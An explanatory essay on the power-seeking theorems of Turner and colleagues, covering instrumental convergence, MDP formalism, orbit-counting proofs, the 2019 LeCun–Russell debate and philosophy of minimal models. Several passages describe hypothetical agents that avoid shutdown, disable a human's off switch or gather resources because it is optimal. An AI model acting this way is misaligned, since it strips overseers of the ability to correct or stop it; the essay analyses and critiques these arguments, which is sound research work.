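# Power-seeking theorems about optimal policies as minimal models of instrumental convergence

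## What is instrumental convergence, and what is an optimal policy?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as survival or resources, because those means serve a wide range of final goals. The worry about artificial intelligence is that a capable system with a harmless goal might still resist shutdown, or gather resources at people's expense, because doing so helps with the goal. The arguments for this were at first informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), from a group led by Alexander Turner at Oregon State University, formalized part of the case. It proved that in certain simplified environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The paper reached its final form in 2021, and its "power-seeking theorems" usually carry that date.

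### The thesis and its two halves

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include self-protection and acquiring resources. His plainest example is a chess robot, which he described in a conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome for its goal. If it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal, it will try to prevent shutdown, even if nobody has built in a fear of death. Such systems will also seek space, time, energy and matter, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

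Omohundro drew on economics to explain why we might expect a real machine to choose so consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever, using fuel and never ending up better off. An agent avoids such losses if it acts as though it maximizes the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Omohundro thought that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such weaknesses and would end up close to the rational agent of economics textbooks.

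The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard wording. According to Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal for many different final goals and in "a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Turner's 2019 post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates the pattern with three odd goals: making paperclips, turning the pixels of a webcam blue, and making people look happy. None of these goals includes having computing power or staying switched on, but both would help an agent achieve any of them.

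The words "a wide range of situations" matter as much as the range of goals. Turner gave the example of someone who has to reach a random point on the globe and will usually start by driving to the airport, since that step serves many different journeys. The owner of a private jet that can take off from anywhere has no reason to take it. Bostrom allowed for similar exceptions. An agent without the technology to turn raw matter into something useful may use up more resources gathering matter than it gains, and software that can copy itself need not care much about any one machine. He also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Most people file their tax returns for good instrumental reasons, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

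Bostrom's "implying that" connects two claims that Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, across many goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Goal Realization can be true even if Goal Pursuit is false. Thorstad observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He mentions, but sets aside, the further difficulty that inferring Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization often assumes that artificial agents have goals and optimize them. Even Goal Pursuit leaves open how much power an agent would seek. An agent could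 want a monthly salary without seeking control over humanity, and Thorstad gives the extreme claim a separate name, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Bostrom recognized the step between a goal being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. He wrote that, other things equal, an agent becomes more likely to recognize its instrumental reasons as its intelligence grows, so he focused on a hypothetical superintelligence. But an agent may recognize a reason and still act on other reasons instead. Bostrom was also less sure than Omohundro that agents would remove every inconsistency, since an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding beliefs that one could exploit. Showing that agents would pursue what is useful to them therefore takes a separate argument, and the kind of argument depends on how one models the agent.

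### States, rewards and policies

Turner and colleagues used Markov decision processes, or MDPs, the standard mathematical setting for choices that unfold over time. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook on reinforcement learning, explain the idea with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. An MDP has states, actions, and probabilities for where each action leads from each state. The robot's two states are a high battery and a low one. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, go back to its base and recharge. Searching may run a high battery down to low or drain a low one completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

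Rewards give the robot something to aim at. In Sutton and Barto's version it earns 1 for each can and loses 3 for each rescue. (In the 2021 theorems a reward function attaches a number to each state and not to events like these, but the role is the same: it stands for the agent's goal.) Because an action can have effects long afterwards, the quantity to maximize is a sum over the whole future,

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

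where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on. The discount rate γ is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 only the next reward counts; close to 1, a reward in the distant future counts almost as much as one now. A policy is a rule that settles, for every state, which action to take or with what probability to take each one. A policy is optimal, for a given reward function and discount rate, if no other policy has a higher expected sum from any state.

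Suppose that, on average, a completed search brings in 2 cans and a period of waiting brings in half a can. Suppose also that a search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and a search on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time. If the robot acts optimally afterwards, the three actions have the following values when the battery is low.

| Action on a low battery | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
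|---|---|---|
| Search | −0.5 | 11.3 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 11.7 |
| Recharge | 0 | 12.4 |

When γ is 0, the optimal policy is to wait. When γ is 0.9, it is to recharge, which earns no reward but lets the robot search again. The change occurs at γ = 2/7, or about 0.29. If the robot were rewarded for delivering mail or watering plants instead, a charged battery would usually still be useful, which is a small example of instrumental convergence. However, if a rescue were worth +3 instead of −3, the optimal policy would be to keep searching on a low battery and never recharge.

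In a model like this, Goal Realization implies Goal Pursuit by definition. The reward function represents everything the agent cares about, so a scruple about robbing banks would already be counted in it as a loss. An optimal policy takes whichever action is best by that measure, so if recharging is best, the robot recharges. This makes theorems easier to prove, but it also means that a proof about optimal policies cannot be evidence for the step from "useful" to "pursued", because the definition of optimality already assumes that step.

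Reinforcement learning starts with a policy, usually a poor one, and adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The trained policy can fall short of the optimum for several reasons. One simple method in Sutton and Barto's chapter estimates the value of each state by averaging the returns that have followed it, and that average converges to the true value only as the number of visits goes to infinity. When there are very many states, separate averages become impractical, so the learner has to fit a function with fewer parameters than there are states and guess about unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. If the can-collecting robot had trained only on short shifts in which the battery never ran low, it would not have learned to recharge. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They added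 that the field works to bring learned policies closer to the optimum, and that they expected their key conclusions to generalize.

### The dispute of 2019

The theorems contributed to an existing debate over whether fear of power-seeking AI merely projects human instincts onto machines. In September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued that it does in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They wrote that people conflate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in the history of our own violent, social line of primates. In their view, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Orangutans are highly intelligent and live largely solitary lives, and the females do not seek dominance.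 To Zador and LeCun, the urge to dominate seemed to have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This objection mostly fails against instrumental convergence. Bostrom had opened his own paper with a warning against reading human motives into machines, and his argument for self-preservation concerns agents that place no value on their own survival but still have goals to achieve. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, made the same reply on Facebook, in a thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described an MDP in which the only reward comes from fetching coffee. It includes a human who has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and a button with which the agent can switch off the human. The optimal policy presses the button, even though the model contains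 no hatred and no survival instinct.

Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", which is true of his example as long as pressing the button carries no penalty. Suppose instead that the coffee is worth 1, the human switches the agent off with probability p, and pressing the button removes that risk but carries a penalty of c. Then the optimal policy presses the button only if p is greater than c. Much of the argument that followed was in effect about the size of c. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguard terms, which amount to a large c for harming people, and that designers could always add new terms when bad behaviour turned up. He also argued that the robot would have no reason to stay on after delivering the coffee, that people could physically attack it, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win. Russell did not believe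 that anyone could work out the right objective in advance and put it into the machine. He pointed out that Facebook itself had stopped maximizing clicks, evidently because clicks had been the wrong objective.

Zador also questioned whether switching off the human is optimal in Russell's example. People might retaliate, and a robot too strong to fear retaliation could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around the off switch. He guessed that the scenarios in which killing everyone is the best plan make up a set of measure close to zero. Russell replied that the solution was optimal in the MDP as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid. His example is enough to refute the claim that a machine needs a survival instinct before it will resist shutdown, but Zador was asking how often goals and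 environments produce that result, which a single example cannot show.

Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can deal with machines whose objectives do not match human values. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent probability of success and that Russell would not. That summary leaves out another of LeCun's objections, which in MDP terms was about trained policies. LeCun wrote that essentially no AI system of the day was autonomous. Engineers trained each system in advance to optimize an objective, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective, so in his view it could not depart from its original behaviour on its own. Russell's argument was about optimal policies, since it concerned any system that works by optimizing a fixed objective, which he thought described nearly all the AI of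 the time.

Turner and colleagues cited both camps and offered their theorems to clarify the debate. They treated optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and traced the tendency to seek power to the structure of the environment, without assuming any human-like instincts. The theorems address Zador's question about how common this tendency is, at least in the environments they studied. They don't resolve LeCun's objection about trained systems, and Turner and colleagues said that extending the theory to learned policies was future work. Citing the theorems as a forecast of what trained systems will do assumes that this work will succeed. The theorems can also be read more modestly as a minimal model, which deliberately leaves out nearly everything to show the effect of a single factor.

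## What do the theorems prove?

Zador asked how often resisting shutdown is the best plan. Turner and colleagues answered a version of that question by counting. They hold the environment fixed, take any reward function, and reshuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. Then they compare how many of the reshuffled versions favour each of two choices.

### Six versions of one goal

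*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the counting with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it immediately. If it goes right, it can end the game at a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order, and the player always brings about the outcome with the highest utility. There are six ways to assign the utilities.

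| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is best in four of the six rows, and any three different numbers give the same split. If death is best in a row, swapping its number with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping its number with the apple's makes the apple best. Each of the two rows where death is best therefore has two partners where survival is best, and no two rows share a partner. The four rows where survival is best can't each be paired with a different row where death is best, because there are only two.

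The 2021 theorems extend this argument to environments in which the agent moves through many states and collects rewards along the way. This requires new definitions, because "number of outcomes" no longer describes what the agent can do.

### Options and POWER

Turner and colleagues begin with a "rewardless" MDP, one that has no reward function yet. They describe each policy by its visit distribution, a list of how much time the policy spends in each state, with later time counting for less:

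f = E[e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent passes through, and e(s) is a list with a 1 in the place for state s and 0 everywhere else. A policy's value under a reward function is the sum of each entry of f multiplied by the reward for that state. Since the visit distributions depend only on the environment and the rewards depend only on the goal, one can vary the goal without changing the agent's options.

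The Pac-Man example becomes an MDP with five states: the start, death, a junction, the cherry and the apple. From the start, the player can go left to death or right to the junction, where it chooses the cherry or the apple. Once it reaches death, the cherry or the apple, it stays there forever. The player therefore has three visit distributions from the start. The one that ends in death has an entry of 1 for the start and γ/(1 − γ) for death, which is the sum γ + γ² + γ³ + ….

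Some options are never better than all the others, whatever the reward function. Suppose the agent could stay at the cherry, stay at the apple, or alternate between them. If one state has a higher reward, the agent does better by staying there, and if the rewards are equal, alternating is only as good as staying. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated and mostly leave it out of the comparison.

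They then define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The formal version, POWER, averages over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards an agent can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its starting state. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

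Suppose that D gives each state an independent, uniformly random reward between 0 and 1. At death, the player receives the same reward r at every step, so V* − R(s) is rγ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by the factor in front leaves r, which averages 1/2, so POWER at death is 1/2. At the junction, the player can settle permanently in whichever of two states has the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so POWER there is 2/3. With n states to choose from, it would be n/(n + 1).

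An option is worth less if the agent can't stay in the state it leads to. Turner and colleagues give the example of a state where the agent can either stay put or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. POWER there is 2/3 when γ is close to 0, since only the next step counts. It falls to 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can spend at most half its time in the neighbouring state, however good that state is.

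An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This definition compares two actions rather than describing a trait of the agent. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives the example of a clown who steals millions of dollars from organized crime and then burns the money. Stealing the money seeks POWER and burning it gives POWER up, so we don't need to decide whether the clown was power-seeking overall.

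For an agent that cares about the distant future, differences in POWER come mainly from irreversible actions. If two states lead to each other in a single step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Walking into the next room barely changes POWER if the agent can walk straight back, whereas shutdown can change it a great deal.

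POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally. As Turner and colleagues point out, there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They give an example with an astronomical number of actions. From one state, the agent can easily reach either of two outcomes. From another, it can reach any of three, but two of them each require one specific action, and practically every other action leads to the third. For a patient agent with uniform random rewards, POWER is higher at the state with three outcomes, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that has never found the two rare actions would do better at the first state, where it can choose between two outcomes instead of being limited to one. In an appendix, they define a version of POWER for the best policy an agent knows, but their theorems use the optimal version.

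### What "most" means

The second quantity in the theorems is optimality probability, the chance that an action is optimal for a reward function drawn at random from D. In the five-state Pac-Man environment with uniform random rewards, going right has an optimality probability of 1/2 when γ is close to 0, because the player compares only the rewards for death and for the junction. As γ approaches 1, the probability rises to 2/3, because two of the three final states lie to the right.

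Both quantities depend on D. If D contains only the reward function that gives 1 to death and 0 to everything else, then death has the maximum possible POWER, and going left is certain to be optimal. An earlier version of the paper avoided such cases by assuming that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. The 2021 version drops that assumption and compares each D with its reshufflings.

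The orbit of a reward function is the set of all the versions that result from permuting which states get which rewards. The table above lists the orbit of one utility function over three outcomes. A distribution over reward functions has an orbit too, which one finds by applying the same permutation to every reward function in it. A quantity f₁ is then at least as great as f₂ "for most" distributions if, for every D,

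(number of members of D's orbit with f₁ > f₂) ≥ (number with f₁ < f₂).

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote within each orbit. Members for which the two quantities are equal aren't counted, and a tie still counts as "most". This makes the word weaker than in ordinary English, where half is not most, but it is also much stronger in that the inequality must hold in every orbit, including those of unusual goals. Since a single known reward function counts as a distribution, the results don't depend on uncertainty about the agent's goal. Whether the number of reshufflings indicates how likely a goal is to come up in practice is a separate question. Thorstad calls the framework the Orbital Markov Model.

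If D draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves D unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The comparison across the orbit then reduces to a single inequality: the favoured option has at least as much POWER, or is at least as likely to be optimal. The older results are therefore a special case of the new ones.

### Why more options cannot lose

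The proof uses the same swap as the Pac-Man table, with more notation. Call the choice with more options A and the one with fewer options B. Suppose that A's options contain a "copy" of B's, meaning that exchanging certain pairs of states turns every option in B into an option in A. Let A(R) and B(R) be the best value the agent can get from each choice under reward function R, and let R′ be the reward function obtained by exchanging the rewards of the same pairs of states.

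1. Suppose B is strictly better under R, so that B(R) > A(R).
2. The exchange moves B's rewards onto the copy of B inside A. Under R′ the copy is therefore worth exactly what B was worth under R, and A is worth at least as much as its copy: A(R′) ≥ B(R).
3. The same exchange moves the copy's rewards onto B. Under R′, B is worth what the copy was worth under R, which was no more than A was worth: B(R′) ≤ A(R).
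4. Putting these together, A(R′) ≥ B(R) > A(R) ≥ B(R′), so A is strictly better under R′.

The exchange thus pairs every reward function that favours B with one that favours A in the same orbit. No two reward functions share a partner, because applying the exchange twice returns the original function. So in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour A as favour B. The argument for POWER is the same, with averages over a distribution in place of single values.

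If the agent has a third choice, C, an exchange that also changes C's value could invalidate the count, because an action is optimal only if it beats every alternative. The results about optimality therefore need conditions on the rest of the environment as well as on A and B.

A single exchange guarantees only that at least as many members of each orbit favour A as favour B. The Pac-Man table had two exchanges, and the majority for A was two to one. Turner and colleagues asked whether more exchanges always produce a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do if the partners are all different. With n such exchanges, at least n times as many members of each orbit favour A as favour B. They proved this for a wider class of decision procedures, which they call retargetable and which includes choosing the best outcome.

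### The results and their conditions

Some of the theorems hold at every discount rate. Others concern an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future, which is the limiting case as the agent discounts later rewards less and less. Rewards collected on the way to wherever the agent ends up don't affect this average. The average depends on the agent's recurrent state distribution, the share of its time that it spends in each state in the long run. A player that ends at the cherry has a recurrent state distribution of 1 for the cherry and 0 for every other state, whatever route it took.

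| Result | Agent | Condition | What wins or draws in every orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | Any discount rate | The options at state s contain a copy of all the undominated options at state s′ | s having more POWER than s′ |
| Proposition 6.9, on POWER | Any discount rate | The options after action a contain a copy of those after a′, and a′ can't lead back to the present state | a leading to more POWER than a′ |
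| Proposition 6.9, on optimality | Any discount rate | The same copy, and from the present state the agent can reach what lies beyond a and a′ only by taking one of them, or an equivalent action | a being optimal over a′ |
| Theorem 6.13 | Average reward | A set D of recurrent state distributions contains a copy of another set D′, and neither shares any states with the remaining undominated ones | Ending up in D over ending up in D′ |
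| Corollary 6.14 | Average reward | The agent can end up for certain in at least two different states where it can stay forever | Ending up anywhere else over ending up in a given one of them |

The second part of each result shows that if the favoured side has an undominated option beyond the copy, the reverse relation fails, so that side is strictly favoured in at least some orbits. This part excludes discount rates of exactly 0 and 1 in Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, and it requires a third state in which the agent can stay in Corollary 6.14. No side can be strictly favoured in every orbit, because a reward function that gives all states the same reward makes every option equally good.

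Proposition 6.9 covers agents with any degree of patience, but its condition is hard to meet. The five-state Pac-Man environment, for example, doesn't meet it. The player reaches a final state in one step by going left, but needs two steps on the right because it must pass through the junction. Swapping states can't turn a one-step path into a two-step path, so the right side doesn't contain a copy of the left.

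This failure can change the result. If the rewards 10, 9, 7, 0 and 0 are distributed among the five states and γ is 1/2, going left to death is optimal in 32 of the 60 possible assignments and going right in the other 28. Death gives the player the same reward at every step, so one high reward is enough. A player that goes right gets the junction's reward and then a fruit's, and needs both to be high. When the player maximizes average reward, the junction's reward no longer matters, and going right is optimal in 40 of the 60 assignments.

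The right side does contain a copy of the left if we add one state to the left, a short dying animation that the player passes through before death. Exchanging the animation with the junction and death with the cherry maps the left side into the right, which also has the apple. By Proposition 6.9, at least as many members of every orbit then favor going right as favor going left, at every discount rate.

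Theorem 6.13 doesn't require the steps along the way to match, so it applies to many more environments. Turner and colleagues note that the environments where people train reinforcement learning agents tend to be regular. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, the sets of places where it can end up in each room differ only in the room number. Irregular randomness makes exactly matching sets harder to find, and the 2021 paper has no theorem for sets that are only nearly alike. All the results assume a finite number of states and an agent that can always see which state it is in.

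### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Designers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. Corollary 6.14 applies if the agent could also reach some other state with certainty and stay there. Ending up outside the shutdown state then wins or draws in every orbit, and it wins outright in some orbits if there are two or more such alternatives.

The corollary concerns where the agent ends up, so showing that it avoids shutdown takes a further step. The corollary covers any state the agent could stay in forever, including a spot in the middle of a room where a robot can idle. An agent maximizing average reward tends not to stay in that particular spot, but it may still pass through it on the way to somewhere else. An agent can't leave a terminal state such as shutdown, so if it is going to end up elsewhere, it has to avoid entering that state at all.

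The size of the effect depends on how many alternatives there are. Turner's 2019 post analyses a tic-tac-toe position in which the states have independent, uniformly random rewards and the agent cares a lot about the future. One move keeps five final positions open, and every other move ends the game. The move that continues the game has a 50 per cent chance of being optimal, compared with 10 per cent for each of the others.

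Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the full Pac-Man game but discard the usual score, so a reward function can assign any number to any state of the game. If a ghost is just to the left, going left leads to one "game over" state, which shows the final position. Going in other directions lets the player reach thousands of other recurrent state distributions, none of which can be reached by going left. By Corollary 6.14, optimal policies for average reward therefore tend not to go left. Most of these reward functions look nothing like Pac-Man's real score, and some make it optimal to die immediately because they rank that "game over" state above every alternative.

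This result concerns immediate death and doesn't rule out dying later. Each "game over" state shows its own final position, so a death in another corner of the maze is a different terminal state and can be one of the alternatives that make immediate death less likely to be optimal. In the 2019 post, every death leads to the same generic screen, so all the deaths together make up one final state among thousands, and optimal policies tend to avoid ghosts altogether. The rules of the game are the same in both versions, but the modeller describes the states differently. Someone modelling shutdown similarly has to choose whether a machine switched off on Monday is in the same state as one switched off on Friday.

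### When seeking POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues use a counterexample to argue that the results are not true by definition. Although POWER measures how well an optimal agent can do, optimal agents do not always tend to move towards it. In the example, which also appears in Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an agent chooses between going north and going northeast. Rewards are independent and uniformly random, and γ approaches 1. Going north leads to POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to only 2/3, yet going northeast is optimal with probability 2/3.

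An environment with three places to end up, X, Y and Z, produces these numbers. North leads to X, where the agent can stay or move on to Y. Northeast leads to Y, where it can stay or move on to Z, but it can't go back to X. From X the agent can reach the best of all three places, so POWER is 3/4. From Y it can reach the better of Y and Z, so POWER is 2/3. But the extra option at X is X itself, which is the best place for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, going north just delays the agent's arrival at Y or Z.

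The two measures diverge because POWER is an average that reflects how much an agent gains from having X available, whereas optimality probability reflects only how many reward functions favour each action. In an average, a large gain for a minority of goals can outweigh a small loss for the majority. In a second example from the 2019 post, with a less even distribution of rewards, entering a dead end is optimal for about 91 per cent of reward functions, although the alternative leaves a choice open.

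The theorems show that when two actions lead to sets of final outcomes that don't overlap, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action with more outcomes tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal for average reward. Going north and going northeast don't meet this condition, because both lead to Y and Z.

The example also shows how much can depend on using average reward. Arriving one step late doesn't change an agent's average reward, so in the environment with X, Y and Z, going north would be optimal under every reward function, though going northeast would often be equally good. With a discount rate between 0 and 1, the delay is a disadvantage, however small, and going northeast is better for more than half of reward functions. That share rises towards two thirds as γ approaches 1. POWER itself changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so if one action strictly seeks more POWER at the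 limit, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues had no such result for optimality and left the connection between average reward and discount rates near 1 to future work.

### One comparison at a time

Pairwise results can't always be combined into a ranking that holds for most distributions. Suppose that, for most distributions, state B has more POWER than state A, and that, for most distributions, state C has more than B. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that it doesn't follow that most distributions put all three in that order, because the members of an orbit for which one comparison holds may not be the ones for which the other holds. If each comparison holds for two thirds of an orbit, both could hold together for as little as one third.

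The same problem arises when an agent makes several decisions in a row. *From single choice to successive choices*, a post that builds on the theorems, describes them as a result about instrumental convergence "for a single choice". For example, an agent might walk down a one-way corridor with ten exits, each leading to a room that it can never leave. At each of the first eight exits it can leave or walk on, and at the end it has to choose between the last two. If all the states have different rewards and the agent maximizes average reward, walking on at the first exit is optimal for nine tenths of the reshuffled reward functions. At the eighth exit, with three rooms left, it is still optimal for two thirds. Walking on keeps more options open at each of the eight exits, and each time it is optimal for most of these reward functions. But an agent that starts at the entrance walks past all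 eight only if the best room is one of the last two, which is true for one fifth of the reward functions.

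## What is a minimal model, and what can be concluded from one?

The power-seeking theorems describe an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system does. The theorems may still be informative, because scientists often learn from false assumptions. For example, physicists calculate the Earth's path around the Sun very accurately by treating the Earth as a single point. But false assumptions can also mislead, and *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) gives Einstein's model of a static universe as an example. Philosophers of science call such deliberate distortions idealizations, and they disagree about what justifies relying on them.

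A minimal model includes only the factors that its author thinks make the difference to a phenomenon, and deliberately leaves out the rest. The economist George Akerlof's model of the used-car market (1970), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists among "caricature" models, comes close to being one. It uses a single factor, that sellers know more than buyers, to explain why used cars sell for so much less than new ones. Suppose that half of all used cars are sound and half are defective. Buyers would pay $10,000 for a sound car and $4,000 for a defective one, but they can't tell which is which, so they offer $7,000. Owners of sound cars who want at least $8,000 keep them. Only defective cars remain on the market, and the price falls to $4,000. Akerlof could have added brand names and repair costs, but they would have made it harder to see the effect of hidden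 information alone.

### Three reasons to distort

The philosopher Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), sorted idealizations by the reason for introducing them. In Galilean idealization, modelers simplify because the full problem is too hard, and they intend to remove the distortion when better methods or faster computers allow. Luo and Chua discuss Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which ignored relativity even though the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. A few years later, Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model. His version accounted for a fine splitting in the spectrum of hydrogen and reproduced Bohr's results when the electron was slow compared with light.

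In minimalist idealization, the modeller leaves a factor out because it makes no important difference to the phenomenon, so a faster computer is no reason to put it back. To justify the omission, the modeller needs grounds for claiming that the factor doesn't matter. Weisberg's remaining kind, multiple-models idealization, involves building several conflicting models because no single one serves every purpose. An ecologist may want a model that is general, precise and realistic, but find that gaining one of these means giving up some of another. That trade-off justifies using several models, and nobody expects one final model to replace the rest. Weather forecasters also run several conflicting models, but Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, objects that Weisberg's category misdescribes this sort of "ensemble" modelling. He also finds the minimalist category too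 minimal.

The same false assumption can be a Galilean or a minimalist idealization, depending on how it is justified. Ignoring friction on a slope is Galilean if the modeler means to add friction later, and minimalist if friction makes no difference to the question. Turner and colleagues treated optimality as a Galilean idealization when they left learned policies to future work. Anyone who defends it as a minimalist one needs a reason to think that falling short of the optimum makes little difference.

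### Why a caricature might explain

Michael Strevens gives one account of how such models explain in *Depth* (2008). He starts with a detailed description of the causes of an event, then removes or blurs details for as long as the description still guarantees the event. The remaining details are the ones that made a difference. If a stone broke a window, for example, the final description leaves out the stone's colour and replaces its exact weight with "heavy enough". A model can then set an irrelevant factor to a convenient false value, such as zero air resistance, without harming the explanation. On this account, a minimal model explains because it is accurate about the factors that matter and wrong only about the others.

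Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, deny that a model's accuracy is what makes it explanatory. Their main example is a crude simulation of a fluid. Particles sit on a hexagonal grid, and each moves one step at a time in one of six directions. When particles collide and their momenta cancel out, each one turns by 60 degrees. Real water is nothing like this, but with thousands of particles and some averaging, the simulation reproduces the parabolic velocity profile of a liquid in a pipe, where the flow is fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

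To explain this success, Batterman and Rice use a method from physics called the renormalization group. Take a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Replace every block of four with a single magnet that points the way most of them did, shrink the grid back to its old spacing, and repeat. Each round discards detail. Systems that start out different but end at the same unchanging description belong to the same universality class, and the details that distinguished them are irrelevant to their large-scale behaviour. Fluids that flow like water share three features with the simulation:

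- particles affect only their near neighbours;
- the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant;
- no direction is special.

For Batterman and Rice, the simulation explains because a mathematical argument shows that everything else about the fluid is irrelevant.

Marc Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, replied that if the simulation explains the water because they belong to the same class, then the water should also explain the simulation, but scientists never explain a simple model by a messy real system. He also argued that belonging to the class is a feature the simulation and the water share, so Batterman and Rice end up with the kind of account they had rejected. And he saw no reason why an explanation that appeals to a shared symmetry must also explain why the symmetry exists.

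McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, answers that Lange has mistaken what needs explaining. Batterman and Rice want to know why so many different fluids flow alike, and neither the simulation nor any one fluid has to explain the other to answer that. This is a fair reply about the direction of explanation, but it gives less help to someone who wants to know whether a model applies to one particular system. They have to show that the system belongs to the class, which in practice means looking for the features its members share. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, gives the example of liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and favour some directions over others, so the ordinary equations for fluids don't work for them without changes. Renormalization cannot explain why liquid crystals have preferred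 directions and water doesn't. Explaining that requires studying the particular fluids.

Both accounts therefore require work outside the model. Strevens's account requires evidence that the omitted factors make no difference, which the model can't provide because it leaves those factors out. Batterman and Rice's account requires a procedure for sorting systems into classes. Physicists have one for fluids and magnets, but Povich notes that Batterman and Rice extend their account to biology without naming a comparable method. Without one, the claim that a model and its target belong to the same class is a conjecture.

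### Fisher's sex ratio

Batterman and Rice's biological case is Ronald Fisher's 1930 argument about why many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females. It is an optimality model, which identifies the trait that would do best and predicts that this trait will be found in nature. The animals themselves don't optimize, so the case also shows what connects an optimum to the behaviour of things that aren't looking for it.

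Every offspring has one father and one mother. Suppose that a generation of 20 males and 80 females has 200 offspring. Each male has 10 on average, and each female has 2.5. A parent with one son and four daughters in this generation, the typical mix, can expect 20 grandchildren, while a parent with five sons can expect 50. If parents pass on a tendency to have sons, this tendency spreads and males become more common. With 50 males and 50 females, every animal has 4 offspring on average, and a parent of five can expect 20 grandchildren whatever the mix. If males outnumber females, daughters have more offspring on average than sons, so the population settles at half and half.

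Cost matters as well. If a son takes twice as much food and care to raise as a daughter, the population settles at one son for every two daughters, so that parents as a whole spend the same on each sex. In general, the share of sons is

C_F / (C_M + C_F)

where C_M and C_F are the average costs of raising a son and a daughter.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but to explain a real population with it, a biologist has to add facts about how that population evolves. Parents must differ in their tendency to have sons, their young must inherit the difference, and selection must have acted on it long and strongly enough to outweigh chance. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, describes a common view that an optimality model explains if it correctly describes the role of natural selection and idealizes only factors that don't matter, such as random drift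 or migration. Rice thinks that the false assumptions in many models work together, so that nobody can separate an accurate part from a distorted one. If he is right, a biologist needs outside evidence even more, because the part about selection can't be vouched for separately.

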